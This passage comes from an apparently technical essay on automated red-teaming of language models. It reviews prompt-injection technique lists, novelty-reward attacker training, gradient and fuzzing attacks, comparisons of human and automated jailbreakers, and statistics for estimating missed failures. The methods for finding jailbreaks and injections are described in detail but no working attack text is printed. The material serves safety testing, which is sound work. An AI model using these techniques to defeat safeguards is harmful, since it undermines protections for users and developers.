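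The free attacker could also use this technique, so a perfect search would have done at least as well without the restriction as with it. The free attacker did 24 points worse, which shows that it divided its attempts badly. Early results may have drawn it towards approaches that were easier to start with but less successful in the end. More attempts of the same kind might not have closed the gap.

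This result depended on somebody choosing a technique that works. An attacker restricted to a poor one would have done worse, so the result doesn't show that restricting an attacker is a good strategy in general. A red team that doesn't know which technique to choose could give each of the 34 in PIAtlas its own search of 150 attempts, but that would take 5,100 attempts per scenario. AutoPI's sweep takes fewer because it makes only four attempts per sub-technique, but it can easily miss a technique that needs more. Fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeals never worked for the sweep, although each worked for at least one of the other attackers.

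According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind rewards its red-teaming system for finding new manipulation techniques, not just new wordings. Like rewards for the distance between attacks, this lets the system explore without a fixed list.

### The list is a prior too

A list replaces the attacker model's ratings of what is worth trying with its writer's judgment. In the mixture formula, u(x) is zero for anything the list omits, so the guaranteed minimum is also zero.

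PIAtlas deliberately covers only how an attacker constructs the text. The benchmark sets where the text goes and what the attacker wants, so a sweep can't find a weakness that depends on a different entry point, or a harm that no benchmark lists. AutoPI also doesn't search for the meaningless-looking strings that optimisation methods produce.

Other omissions are accidental. Damianakis and Psounis report, from their earlier work on PIAtlas, that the usual benchmarks for AI agents contain attacks from only two to four of the six classes. Disguised text, social engineering and imitation of the conversation's structure were much more common in attacks on live defences than in the curated collections. A list built from the benchmarks alone would therefore have left out classes of attack that real attackers rely on. PIAtlas fills those gaps but will have others, and Damianakis and Psounis expect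 it to grow. As techniques are added, the same set of attacks covers a smaller share of the list, so coverage of 31 out of 34 doesn't show how many techniques exist.

A more immediate problem is that AutoPI's sweep prompts the attacker model for only one sub-technique at a time, while the typical hand-written injection in the PIAtlas collection uses three techniques from two classes. There are 8,646 pairs of sub-techniques and 374,660 groups of three, so a full sweep of combinations would soon become impractical. The attacker model combined techniques in some attacks anyway, but the sweep did not direct it to.

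For the toy target, a list of single features has 50 + 20 + 100 = 170 entries. When a sweep reaches the needed language, the attacker model still chooses the format and topic from its prior, so the attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The attempts for the needed format and the needed topic each have a one in 100,000 chance. A whole sweep therefore succeeds about 1.2 times in 10,000, and the search needs about 1.4 million attempts on average. That is a seventh as many as sampling from the prior needs, but 14 times as many as drawing evenly from the full grid.

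Suppose the person who wrote the list forgot the needed language. The search can then try all 98,000 combinations in the grid and show full coverage of the list without finding the failure. An ordinary sample from the attacker model would still have a one-in-ten-million chance of finding it, so a red team should use only part of its budget on the list and the rest on sampling from the attacker model without it.

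## Rewarding attacks for being new

A novelty bonus makes a search explore without a preset list. The search records the attacks it has tried and gives a new attack extra reward if it differs from them.

### How the bonus changes the objective

The best-known version is curiosity-driven red-teaming, from 2024. Ordinary training maximises the judge's score minus the KL penalty for moving away from the prior. Hong and colleagues add an entropy term and two novelty rewards, so the attacker model maximises the average of

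R(y) − β ln( π(x) / prior(x) ) − λ_E ln π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)

Here x is an attack, y is the target's answer, R(y) is the judge's score and π is the attacker model's current distribution. The researchers choose β and the three λ values, which weight the terms.

The entropy term, −λ_E ln π(x), favours attacks that the attacker model currently rates as improbable. The value of −ln π(x) is 4.6 for an attack the model writes once in a hundred attempts and 16.1 for one it writes once in ten million. The term discourages the model from settling on a few attacks, but it does not track which attacks the model has already tried. Hong and colleagues point out that a model can stay random and still repeat a few earlier attacks.

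The novelty rewards, B₁ and B₂, compare x with every attack written earlier in training. B₁ falls as x shares more short word sequences with earlier attacks. B₂ compares meaning, using a separate model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction for texts with similar meanings. B₂ falls as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of x and earlier attacks rises. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles.

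One can work out the best possible distribution in the same way as for ordinary training. If N(x) is the total novelty reward at a given moment, the best distribution gives x a probability proportional to

prior(x)^(β/(β + λ_E)) × e^((R + N(x))/(β + λ_E))

The exponent on the prior is below 1, so the entropy term makes the prior more even. If λ_E equals β, the exponent is one half. Two attacks that earn the same reward but have priors that differ by a factor of 100,000 then end up with probabilities that differ by a factor of only 316.

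The novelty reward can close the rest of the gap. In the earlier example with β at 0.05, an easy fault stayed 100,000 times likelier than the toy failure even after ideal training. Without any entropy term, an extra novelty reward of about 0.58 for the toy failure would make the two equally likely, because e^(0.58/0.05) is about 100,000. In principle, a novelty bonus can therefore make a rare attack more likely relative to an easier one that works equally well, which ordinary training can't do.

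### The first experiments

The early results come from attackers and targets much weaker than today's. Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, as the attacker. In one test, it added a few words to the beginning of a film review in an attempt to make another copy of GPT-2 continue it with something toxic. Curiosity-driven training produced about as many toxic continuations as plain reinforcement learning, from much more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it produced more toxic replies and more varied prompts.

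The novelty rewards accounted for most of the increase in variety. The entropy term alone slightly increased the variety of meaning and had no effect on the variety of wording. Strengthening the KL penalty gave more varied prompts, but fewer of them worked.

Hong and colleagues also found 196 prompts that led a Llama 2 chatbot to give replies rated as toxic. The chatbot had given no such replies to a published set of test prompts. The judge seems to have misrated some of the 196 replies. In one example printed in the paper, the chatbot replies that a language model can't become a doctor, and the judge gives this reply a 94% chance of being toxic.

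A bonus based on average similarity becomes less useful as the record grows. Suppose the record holds 10,000 similar attacks, and the attacker model finds an odd one whose similarity to them is 0.1. Repeating the odd attack 100 times raises its average similarity to the record only to about 0.11, so the hundredth copy still counts as almost entirely new. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing each attack with only the 16 most similar ones in the record. Once the record holds 16 copies of an attack, another copy has a similarity of 1 to all of them and gets the lowest possible novelty reward.

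DiveR-CT also treats success as a constraint. The attacker model maximises novelty while keeping the average judge score above a threshold, and the weight on success rises automatically when the average falls below it. Zhao and colleagues argue that a red team has little reason to prefer a reply scored 0.96 for harm to one scored 0.83. At a success rate of about 87%, DiveR-CT's attacks were slightly more varied in meaning than those from curiosity-driven training, with an average distance of 0.378 against 0.360. Plain reinforcement learning scored 0.031. With a judge that covered more kinds of harm, only DiveR-CT, of the three methods, also found attacks related to cybersecurity.

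Beutel and colleagues look for variety before training begins. A language model first writes a long list of goals for the attacker, each with its own test of success. The attacker model then writes several attacks in a row on the same goal, and from the second attack onwards its reward depends on

1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attack in the row)

They multiply this by the score for success instead of adding it, so an attack that is new but doesn't work earns almost nothing. One version also removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so that the reward depends more on the style of the attack. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the methods compared as follows, where higher numbers in the last two columns mean more variety:

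| Method | Success rate | Variety of attacks | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven training | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, one attack at a time | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, several attacks in a row | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with the reward for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

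The varied goals probably contributed less than they appear to in the table. The attacker model had to produce an answer that was harmful in general and also met the specific goal, but it often ignored the goal. The versions that wrote several attacks in a row met it only 3% of the time.

Rewarding variety can still make training unstable. In 2026, Padmakumar and colleagues found that a variety reward slightly lowered the attacker model's success rate on goals used in training and raised it on new goals. But when they added the reward to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed, and they couldn't explain why.

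### When old attacks stop earning rewards

Another approach changes what the attacker model aims for. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each option in proportion to its reward instead of concentrating on the best. Lee and colleagues applied the idea to red-teaming. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, describe the method, which trains the attacker model to minimise

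( ln π(x) + ln Z − ln W(x) )²

where W(x) = prior(x) × e^(score/β) and Z is a constant that the training also learns. If this error is zero for every attack, π(x) equals W(x)/Z. An ordinary update makes a successful attack likelier whenever it scores above average, however common it already is. A GFlowNet update makes it less likely if the model already writes it more often than its share. The method can also learn from stored attacks, so it can keep using a rare success that the model no longer writes.

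However, W(x)/Z is the same distribution that ideal training with a KL penalty would reach, so the toy failure would still be 100,000 times less likely than the easy fault. Zhao and colleagues object that the method does not encourage a search for new kinds of attack, and that it relied on 3,003 harmful prompts collected by people as a starting point. Yun and colleagues likewise found that GFlowNet attackers mostly produced variations of a few easy attacks.

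Active Attacks removes the reward for those easy attacks by repairing the target. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The attacker model trains against the target, and the system saves every attack that works.
2. The target trains to refuse all the attacks saved so far.
3. The attacker model returns to its original weights and starts again against the repaired target.
4. After the last round, a final attacker model learns from the attacks saved in all rounds.

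Yun and colleagues report that Active Attacks found attacks in 6 of their judge's 11 hazard categories, while the other methods each found attacks in only one. Plain reinforcement learning and a version with a novelty reward both produced prompts about breaking into computer networks, and the GFlowNet attacker produced prompts about finding someone's home address. The evidence for these counts is a table with six example prompts per method. Not all six categories represent serious failures, since the example for specialised advice is an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus.

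A test with more data supports the same conclusion. When Yun and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to refuse the GFlowNet's attacks, 31.28% of the attacks from Active Attacks still worked. When they instead trained it to refuse the attacks from Active Attacks, only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's attacks worked. The 31.28% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, but results on three other targets were similar. The repairs in Active Attacks added only about 6% to the training time.

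Most attacks found against a repaired target also work on the original. About 89% of the final attacks succeeded, averaged over the four original targets.

Tava found that repairing the target only delayed the narrowing of attacks, but Tava's attacker model kept its learned behavior from one update to the next. Active Attacks resets the attacker model, which may explain why it did better. For a very rare failure, though, the reset only restores the prior. Once the easy fault is repaired, it no longer competes with the toy failure, but the toy failure's probability is back at one in ten million. Yun and colleagues also found that the variety of attacks stopped increasing after about five rounds.

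### A team of chess players

A novelty bonus can also reward a searcher for differing from other searchers. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of ten AlphaZero chess players this way in *Diversifying AI*. The players share one neural network, which receives a label identifying which of the ten is choosing a move. Player 0 is rewarded only for winning. Each of the others is also rewarded for reaching positions unlike those of its most similar teammate, measured by the average placement of the pieces.

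The reward for being different falls to zero at a set distance and becomes a penalty beyond it. This keeps the players from adopting bad moves just to stand out. They still developed different styles, with different pawn structures, castling habits and openings.

Zahavy and colleagues then tested the team on puzzles that chess engines find hard, with 100 million passes of tree search per position. They compared the team with its player 0, which was usually at least as good as an AlphaZero trained alone on the same number of games. In the third column, a fixed rule picks one player's answer without knowing the solution. In the last column, the team gets credit if any player solves the puzzle.

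| Puzzle set | Number of puzzles | Gain over player 0, one answer picked by rule | Gain over player 0, any player's answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS | about 1,000 | 0.39% | 2.63% |
| Lichess | about 500 | 1.67% | 2.52% |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | 9.16% | 15.79% |
| Penrose | 53 | −0.61% | 4.41% |
| Challenge | 15 | 0% | 11.1% |

The last column is the relevant one for red-teaming, because a red team can try every player's suggestion on the target and let the judge decide which ones work. Some of that gain could come from having ten attempts, so Zahavy and colleagues also had player 0 repeat its search with different random seeds. On the Lichess puzzles, with a smaller team, different players solved more puzzles than the same number of repeated searches by player 0.

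Changing the starting positions in training had a far larger effect. A smaller version of AlphaZero solved 3.64% of the Penrose puzzles after ordinary training, but 96.23% after the researchers let it start training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. Most of the difficulty therefore came from never having met such positions. Rewarding the players for being different exposed them to only some of the positions they were missing, and a red team usually doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs to supply.

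### New wording, old attack

An attacker model can earn a novelty bonus without finding anything new. Beutel and colleagues noticed that their attacker could raise its score by padding attacks with arbitrary text, so they added a length penalty. They also found that attacks from curiosity-driven training scored fairly well for variety but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". Yun and colleagues saw the same problem in their version with a novelty reward. Its prompts were far apart by cosine distance, yet the printed examples were all about weaknesses in computer networks.

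More recent attackers have this problem too. RL-Hammer is an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Its developers tested rewards for differences in wording and for distance between embeddings. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacker could satisfy these rewards by rewording its attacks while still exploiting the same weakness. PISmith, a similar system, encourages randomness in the choice of tokens but also kept returning to similar strategies.

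This matters when developers use the attacks to repair a target. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of its attempts during training and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each system's attacks and tested both copies with three other attack methods. PISmith's attacks were less useful for training the model. The strongest of the three methods still succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

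Embeddings make this kind of gaming easy because they combine everything about a text. *CoFiBreak* (2026) points out that two attacks can have distant embeddings even when they use the same trick, simply because they request different harmful things. Beutel and colleagues address this by removing the goal from the embedding. *CoFiBreak* instead has a language model identify the strategy behind each attack and rewards the attacker for covering more strategies. Against leading models, it found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful strategies as the best earlier method. But its list of strategies is fixed, so the attacker gets no credit for using a strategy that isn't on the list.

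PIPETTE breaks down the attacks found so far into a small set of recurring components, rather than using a fixed list, and gives extra reward to a successful attack that those components can't explain. Adaptive attackers succeeded in between 0% and 10% of attempts against three target models trained on the results. PIPETTE also changes how the target trains, so this resistance can't be attributed to the reward for new strategies alone.

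Better measures of novelty make the bonus harder to earn with superficial changes, but they only compare an attack with earlier ones. If the record contains only the easy fault, nearly all of the toy target's 100,000 combinations are new, and only one of them is the failure. The bonus moves the search away from what it has tried but doesn't indicate which new direction leads to a fault.

### The bonus comes after the draw

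Bandit rules and PUCT choose from a list, so they can give a bonus to an untried option. When an attacker model writes free text, its training gives the bonus only to attacks the model has already written.

The bonus that Tuyls and colleagues tested on reasoning tasks also applies only to answers the model has already sampled. During training, the bonus compares each answer only with others in the same batch, so it doesn't discourage the model from repeating answers from earlier batches.

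They also use novelty without training, by drawing a large pool of answers and checking a small, varied selection. In a protein design test with 2,048 candidates per pool, this reduced the average number of checks needed to find a plausible protein from 240.3 to 6.7. That is very useful if each check requires laboratory work. But the model still had to generate every candidate, and selection cannot help if the pool contains no good one.

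A bonus can make the toy failure more likely before the first success. If training on an easier fault has made that failure a hundred times less likely, a bonus that only undoes this narrowing restores the original probability, which is a hundred times higher than under the narrowed model but no higher than under the prior.

The novelty bonus can help more if it also rewards unusual parts of an attack. The attacker model writes in the needed language once in a thousand prompts. The first such prompt will almost certainly not trigger the failure, and the judge gives no partial credit, but the unusual language earns a large bonus, so the model begins to use it more. The same can happen with the needed format. If the model ended up using all 50 languages, 20 formats and 100 topics equally often, the chance that a prompt triggers the failure would rise to one in 100,000. This is the same chance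 as drawing evenly from a complete list, without anyone having to write the list.

This works only if failed attacks can receive the bonus. When training multiplies novelty by success, as Beutel and colleagues do, a failed prompt in the needed language gets almost no reward, so training does not encourage the model to use that language again. Adding the two rewards instead gives failed prompts credit for novelty, but it also rewards useless novelty. DiveR-CT falls between the two because it lets some new attacks fail as long as the average score stays above the threshold.

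Rewarding novelty can mean rewarding incoherent text. Tuyls and colleagues found that their selection method didn't help when they sampled the pool of answers at a high temperature, probably because garbled answers looked new without being correct. The method also didn't help, or made results worse, with the weakest models they tested, whose embeddings may be poorer.

If rewording an English prompt earns the same novelty bonus as switching to an unfamiliar language, the attacker model can earn the bonus with English prompts alone. It already writes those easily, so training will mostly reinforce them, and prompts in the language needed to expose the failure may stay as rare as before.

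## Attacks that come from outside the attacker model

A red team can take test inputs from sources that don't share the attacker model's prior, instead of rewarding that model for novelty. These sources include the target model's gradients, random mutation, user conversations and human experts. As with a second attacker model, a new source helps only if it finds failures that the first one misses.

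Suppose each of two searches misses a particular failure with a chance of 0.9. If their misses are independent, both miss it with a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the second search always misses what the first one misses, the chance stays at 0.9 and the second search adds nothing. In general,

chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses when A has missed

A second search's overall success rate can be a misleading measure of how much it adds to the first. If the first search finds 10 of 100 faults, a second that finds 12, including the same 10, brings the total to 12, while one that finds only 5, all of them new, brings it to 15.

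Some figures from Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, show how much real methods overlap. They ran six automated attacks on the same 240 harmful requests, against versions of a small Llama model with different defences. The attacks included gradient-guided search, mutation and prompts written by a language model. The last column is a calculation from the six separate success rates:

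| Defence | Best single attack | At least one of the six | At least one, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 86.5% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 11.9% |

The six methods together did considerably better than the best one alone, so they did not overlap completely. But they did worse than independent methods would have. Some requests are probably harder for every method, so the methods tend to fail on the same ones.

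### Following the target's gradients

Anyone who has the target's weights can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the probability of a particular answer. Gradient-guided search uses this calculation to estimate which token swaps will bring the target closer to complying, then tests those swaps and keeps the best. No language model has to propose the text, so the search can reach strings that an attacker model would almost never write. If the attacker model gave each token of a twenty-token string a probability of one in 10,000, the whole string would have a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰.

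*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that GCG, a well-known gradient-based attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to produce a string of twenty tokens. There are about 10⁹⁴ such strings, and GCG can find one that works in 256,000 queries only because the gradient narrows the choice at each step.

Developers of closed models don't release the weights, so an outside red team would have to run the search on another model and hope the result transfers. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) cites evidence that strings found this way can work across model families. But the substitute's gradients can't guide the search to a fault that exists only in the target.

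Gradients can also mislead an attacker. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect, and they generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Still, their own gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against one defence, compared with 98% for their reinforcement learning attack.

### Random changes and fuzzing

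Software testers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many random or slightly altered inputs. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) describes GPTFuzz as applying this idea to prompts by mutating seed prompts.

Random mutation doesn't depend on the probability a language model assigns to the result. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to replace one token in a twenty-token seed prompt. If one of them triggers a failure, random swaps find it after about a million attempts on average, even if the attacker model assigns the finished prompt a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰. If the failure needs two particular swaps, the average rises to about half a trillion attempts. Random mutation is therefore useful mainly when the seed is already close to a prompt that triggers a failure. Most of the altered prompts also make little sense.

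Using a language model to suggest the mutations keeps the prompts readable but brings a prior back into the search. In one of Nasr and colleagues' attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro used earlier attempts and their scores to propose eight new versions per round. It tried many encodings, languages, formats and disguises, but at a glance the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. The search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries.

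### Turning common inputs into uncommon ones

A learned prior can also show a search what to avoid. Pavese, Soremekun and colleagues (2018), in *Inputs from Hell*, start with a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid input to a program. Each rule offers several options, such as the digits that can appear in a number. The method has four steps:

1. Analyse sample inputs and count how often each option occurs.
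2. Replace each count w with 1/w.
3. Rescale the results for each rule so that they add up to 1.
4. Generate new inputs with these probabilities.

If three options occur 90, 9 and 1 times, their learned probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. After inversion they are about 0.01, 0.10 and 0.89. The grammar keeps the unusual inputs valid. Inverting a language model's token probabilities directly would produce gibberish, because most improbable tokens make no sense in context and there would be no grammar to exclude them.

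Pavese and colleagues tested 11 programs that read web and data formats, learning the probabilities for each format from five sample files. In every program, inputs generated by inverting these probabilities reached 6 to 25 pieces of code (methods) that the samples never used. Two of these inputs crashed Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript, by using a legal but uncommon way of assigning several variables at once.

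However, inputs generated with the ordinary learned probabilities and those generated with the inverted ones showed no significant difference in which code they reached at least once. Inversion mainly changed how often the tests used each part of a program. It made little difference for CSS style sheets, because the learned probabilities were already almost even.

Inversion also creates blind spots. In the paper's example, the only sample is 1 \* (2 + 3), so the learned probabilities allow only the digits 1, 2 and 3. Inversion gives any option with a count of zero an infinite weight, so the inverted version uses only the other seven digits. Neither version would produce 2 + 7, which needs a digit from each set. *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* (2025) compares its own method with both versions and with a generator that chooses evenly among the options and so could produce 2 + 7.

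Inversion works well on the toy target when the unlikely options have equal priors. Suppose English has a prior of 0.951 and the other 49 languages have 0.001 each, while one format has 0.81 and the other 19 have 0.01 each. All topics are equally likely. Inversion then gives the needed combination a chance of about 1/49 × 1/19 × 1/100, or one in 93,000, slightly better than a uniform draw. But if one of the unneeded languages had a prior of one in a million, inversion would give that language about 95% of the attempts. The needed language's chance would drop to roughly one in a thousand, the same as its prior.

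### What users type

Conversations with real users are drawn from the deployment distribution d, not the attacker model's q. The failure in the earlier example has a probability of one in ten million under q and one in 100,000 under d, so a random sample of 300,000 user conversations is as likely to contain it as 30 million prompts from the attacker model, though the judge still has to recognise it.

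Padmakumar and colleagues mention work that extracts attack tactics from real users' conversations to make automated attacks more varied. An attacker model can then combine a tactic it would rarely have generated on its own with many different requests.

Conversation logs have gaps too. A new product has no logs before release, and logs from an older product can't show how people will use a new feature. They also represent past users, who may differ from future attackers. Red teams seem to make little use of what is available. *Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews with 15 red-teamers, found that few drew on user research to decide which harms to look for.

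### People and programs on the same targets

Human experts bring their own experience and habits to a search for failures. They are hard to compare with automated attackers, partly because red-teaming has no standard measure of success, as *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out. Most studies report total successes, but the number of failures that only the humans or only the automated attackers found is more useful for choosing a second source of attacks.

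Li and colleagues compared their six automated attacks with experienced human red-teamers. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people tried each request separately. The paper reports total successes, but subtracting one total from the other gives a minimum for the requests that only people broke:

| Defence | People succeeded, out of 240 | At least one automated attack succeeded | Only people succeeded, at least |
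|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 124 | 20 | 104 |
| LAT | 181 | 24 | 157 |
| DERTA | 211 | 164 | 47 |

The automated attacks may also have broken some requests that the people couldn't. For DERTA, there could be up to 29 of these.

The human attackers could hold a conversation, while each automated attack sent a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Much of the gap may therefore reflect the limits of automated attacks in 2024, since many newer attacker models also hold conversations.

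*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a website with 30 challenges such as extracting a secret from a chatbot. Users who worked only by hand solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried, while those who used some automation solved 69.5%. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0. In one challenge, an automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up.

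These figures again measure total successes, and users chose their own methods, so skill and persistence may explain part of the difference. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual sessions. The results list two challenges that nobody solved by hand and one that nobody solved with automation. But the paper also gives a manual solving time for one of the first two, and the third had only about two automated attempts. The data are therefore weak evidence about failures that only manual or only automated attacks can find. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, which develops automated red-teaming tools.

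Nasr and colleagues come closest to counting the attacks that only one method finds. They held a competition with more than 500 participants and compared the results with their automated search on 29 shared scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), with up to 800 queries each. That leaves nine scenarios where only people succeeded and none where only the search did.

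That result compares one run of the search with a crowd. Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have done much better, because results varied a lot from run to run. Among the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. The crowd's advantage may therefore have come largely from having many different people, as one would expect if individuals have different blind spots.

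By July 2026, model-guided red-teaming had overtaken human red-teaming on at least one set of tasks. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people succeeded in 13%, so only GPT-Red succeeded in at least 71% of them. OpenAI doesn't report the share in which only people succeeded.

Another comparison held the available techniques constant. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

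| Target | Universal attacks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal attacks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The experts found far more failures than the random attacks did, but in the same areas. Across the five areas for Grok and Gemini, the random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts exploited known weak points better and didn't uncover a different kind of weakness. The correlation is good evidence that both sets of attacks did best in the same areas, but it doesn't show whether they found the same failures within an area. Both sets also used the same 67 building blocks, so neither could reveal a failure that required something else.

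*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) shows more clearly why an automated search misses what people find. The target was a real computer network, not an AI model. The agent, ARTEMIS, had missed some vulnerabilities that human professionals found. The researchers gave it hints about four of these, varying the level of detail and allowing up to two hours for each level. ARTEMIS found all four at least once, but with only the vaguest hints it rarely found the intended one and often reported other, mostly minor problems.

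ARTEMIS could therefore carry out the attacks but didn't recognise where to try them. A hint from a person changed what the agent looked for, much as a list of techniques does for an attacker model. For failures of this kind, a person may need to supply only the idea for an attack, which the agent can then carry out.

Even a fair count would not isolate the difference between people and programs if the two received different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that instructions for people tend to be longer and more field-specific, while those for AI agents are more often about harm in general. An agent given the instructions written for an expert might find different failures.

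### Harms missing from the benchmark

Benchmarks that compare people with automated attackers usually fix the list of harms in advance. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that this favours automation. A program can search a fixed list faster than a person can, but it won't detect that the list is incomplete. Gaikwad calls the difference between the users a benchmark covers and those a system serves the "threat-model coverage gap".

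Cryptography provides a precedent. For years, researchers judged bank security mainly by the strength of its mathematics. Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993 and found that almost all of it came from flaws in implementation and human procedures. Medicine had a similar problem with pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin, and a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

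Gaikwad's own test used 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English benchmark, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. None drew an unsafe answer in English, but 35 of 375 (9.3%) did after machine translation into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. With only 75 English attempts, the true rate of unsafe answers in English could still be as high as about 4%.

The paper's statistical test gives a probability of 0.0013 for a difference this large if the true rates were equal. But it treats the 375 translated requests as separate cases, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages, so the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. A small classifier judged the answers, and no native speaker checked them. Gaikwad describes the experiment as an existence proof and says it can't separate the effects of translation errors, classifier errors and the target's weaker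 training in these languages.

The test supports adding languages to a benchmark, but it doesn't show that a program couldn't have found these failures. Once Gaikwad had chosen the languages, a program found them in about two hours on a laptop, using harms from the English benchmark. A search that tries every language on a list, as in forced exploration, could find them too.

Gaikwad also cites MM-ART and UbuntuGuard. MM-ART, an automated method, found up to 195% more failures in non-English conversations with several turns than in single English messages. This comparison changes both the language and the number of turns, so it can't show how much the language mattered. UbuntuGuard offers better support for involving people from outside the developers' own setting. It uses queries written by 155 African experts in various fields, and it found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how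 safe models are in other languages.

This is consistent with the finding that automation often does better within a fixed scope, which Gaikwad accepts. Gaikwad proposes separately measuring how efficiently a search covers the listed harms and how quickly new kinds of harm are found. Gaikwad writes that the argument would fail if an automated attacker limited to an English-centred list found local harms as often as people from the places concerned.

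Automated systems can extend their own scope to some degree. ASPIRE derived possible entry points from an agent's specification, and Beutel and colleagues had a language model write the list of attack goals. But such a list still depends on which harms the model generates. The agent that Dheekonda and colleagues describe has more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways to transform a prompt, yet a human operator still tells it what to look for.

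Reports after release can add missing harms to the list. Gaikwad agrees that they help, but notes that databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news. A harm may stay off the list if people can't report it in a language or place that developers follow, even if developers respond quickly to the reports they receive.

Outside testers can sometimes find such a harm before release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. It adds that human testing is particularly useful where no reliable benchmark exists, and that developers can turn the findings into automated tests. An attacker model can then search for more inputs that cause the failure, even though nobody had told it to look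 for that failure before.

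## Estimating what a search has missed

Even a red team that combines several sources of attacks finds only a limited number of failures, or none. To judge the remaining risk, it has to estimate what it missed. It can use statistics from the search itself, or it can run the same search on a target with deliberately planted failures and count how many the search finds.

### What an empty search rules out

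The rule that a search needs about 3/p independent draws for a 95% chance of hitting a failure with probability p also works in reverse. If p were above 3/n, n draws would all miss less than 5% of the time. So after n misses one can be 95% confident that

failure rate ≤ 3/n (approximately)

Half a million draws without a failure therefore imply a failure rate below six in a million. The toy target fails once in ten million draws, so this test would usually miss its fault.

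The rate covers only failures that the judge recognises. If the judge overlooks half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles. Training the attacker model during the search also weakens the result, because the draws then come from different distributions and the bound applies only to the average failure rate over the run.

The bound also applies to the failure rate under the proposal distribution q, not the deployment distribution d. If no input is more than R times as likely in deployment as in the search, the failure rate in deployment is at most R times the rate under q, which gives a bound of 3R/n. In the earlier example, a failure had a probability of one in ten million under q and one in 100,000 under d, so R is at least 100. After half a million misses, the bound on the deployment rate is then six in 10,000 at best. For free text, R is usually unknown, and it is infinite if truncation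 excludes something that users type. Drawing a tenth of the attempts from real conversations, a mixture like the one in forced exploration, would cap R at 10.

An empty sample also can't distinguish between very small rates. As Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, the sample average is almost always zero whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

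### Kinds of failure seen only once

A search that has found some failures gives more information. *STADS* (2018) compares fuzzing to a biologist's survey of species. A species can be a path through the program's code, and the tester wants to know how likely the next input is to reveal a new one. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is

f₁ / n

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. To see why, set aside one of the n inputs and check whether its species appears among the others. It doesn't if that species appeared only once, so a share f₁/n of the inputs would have been discoveries if they had come last.

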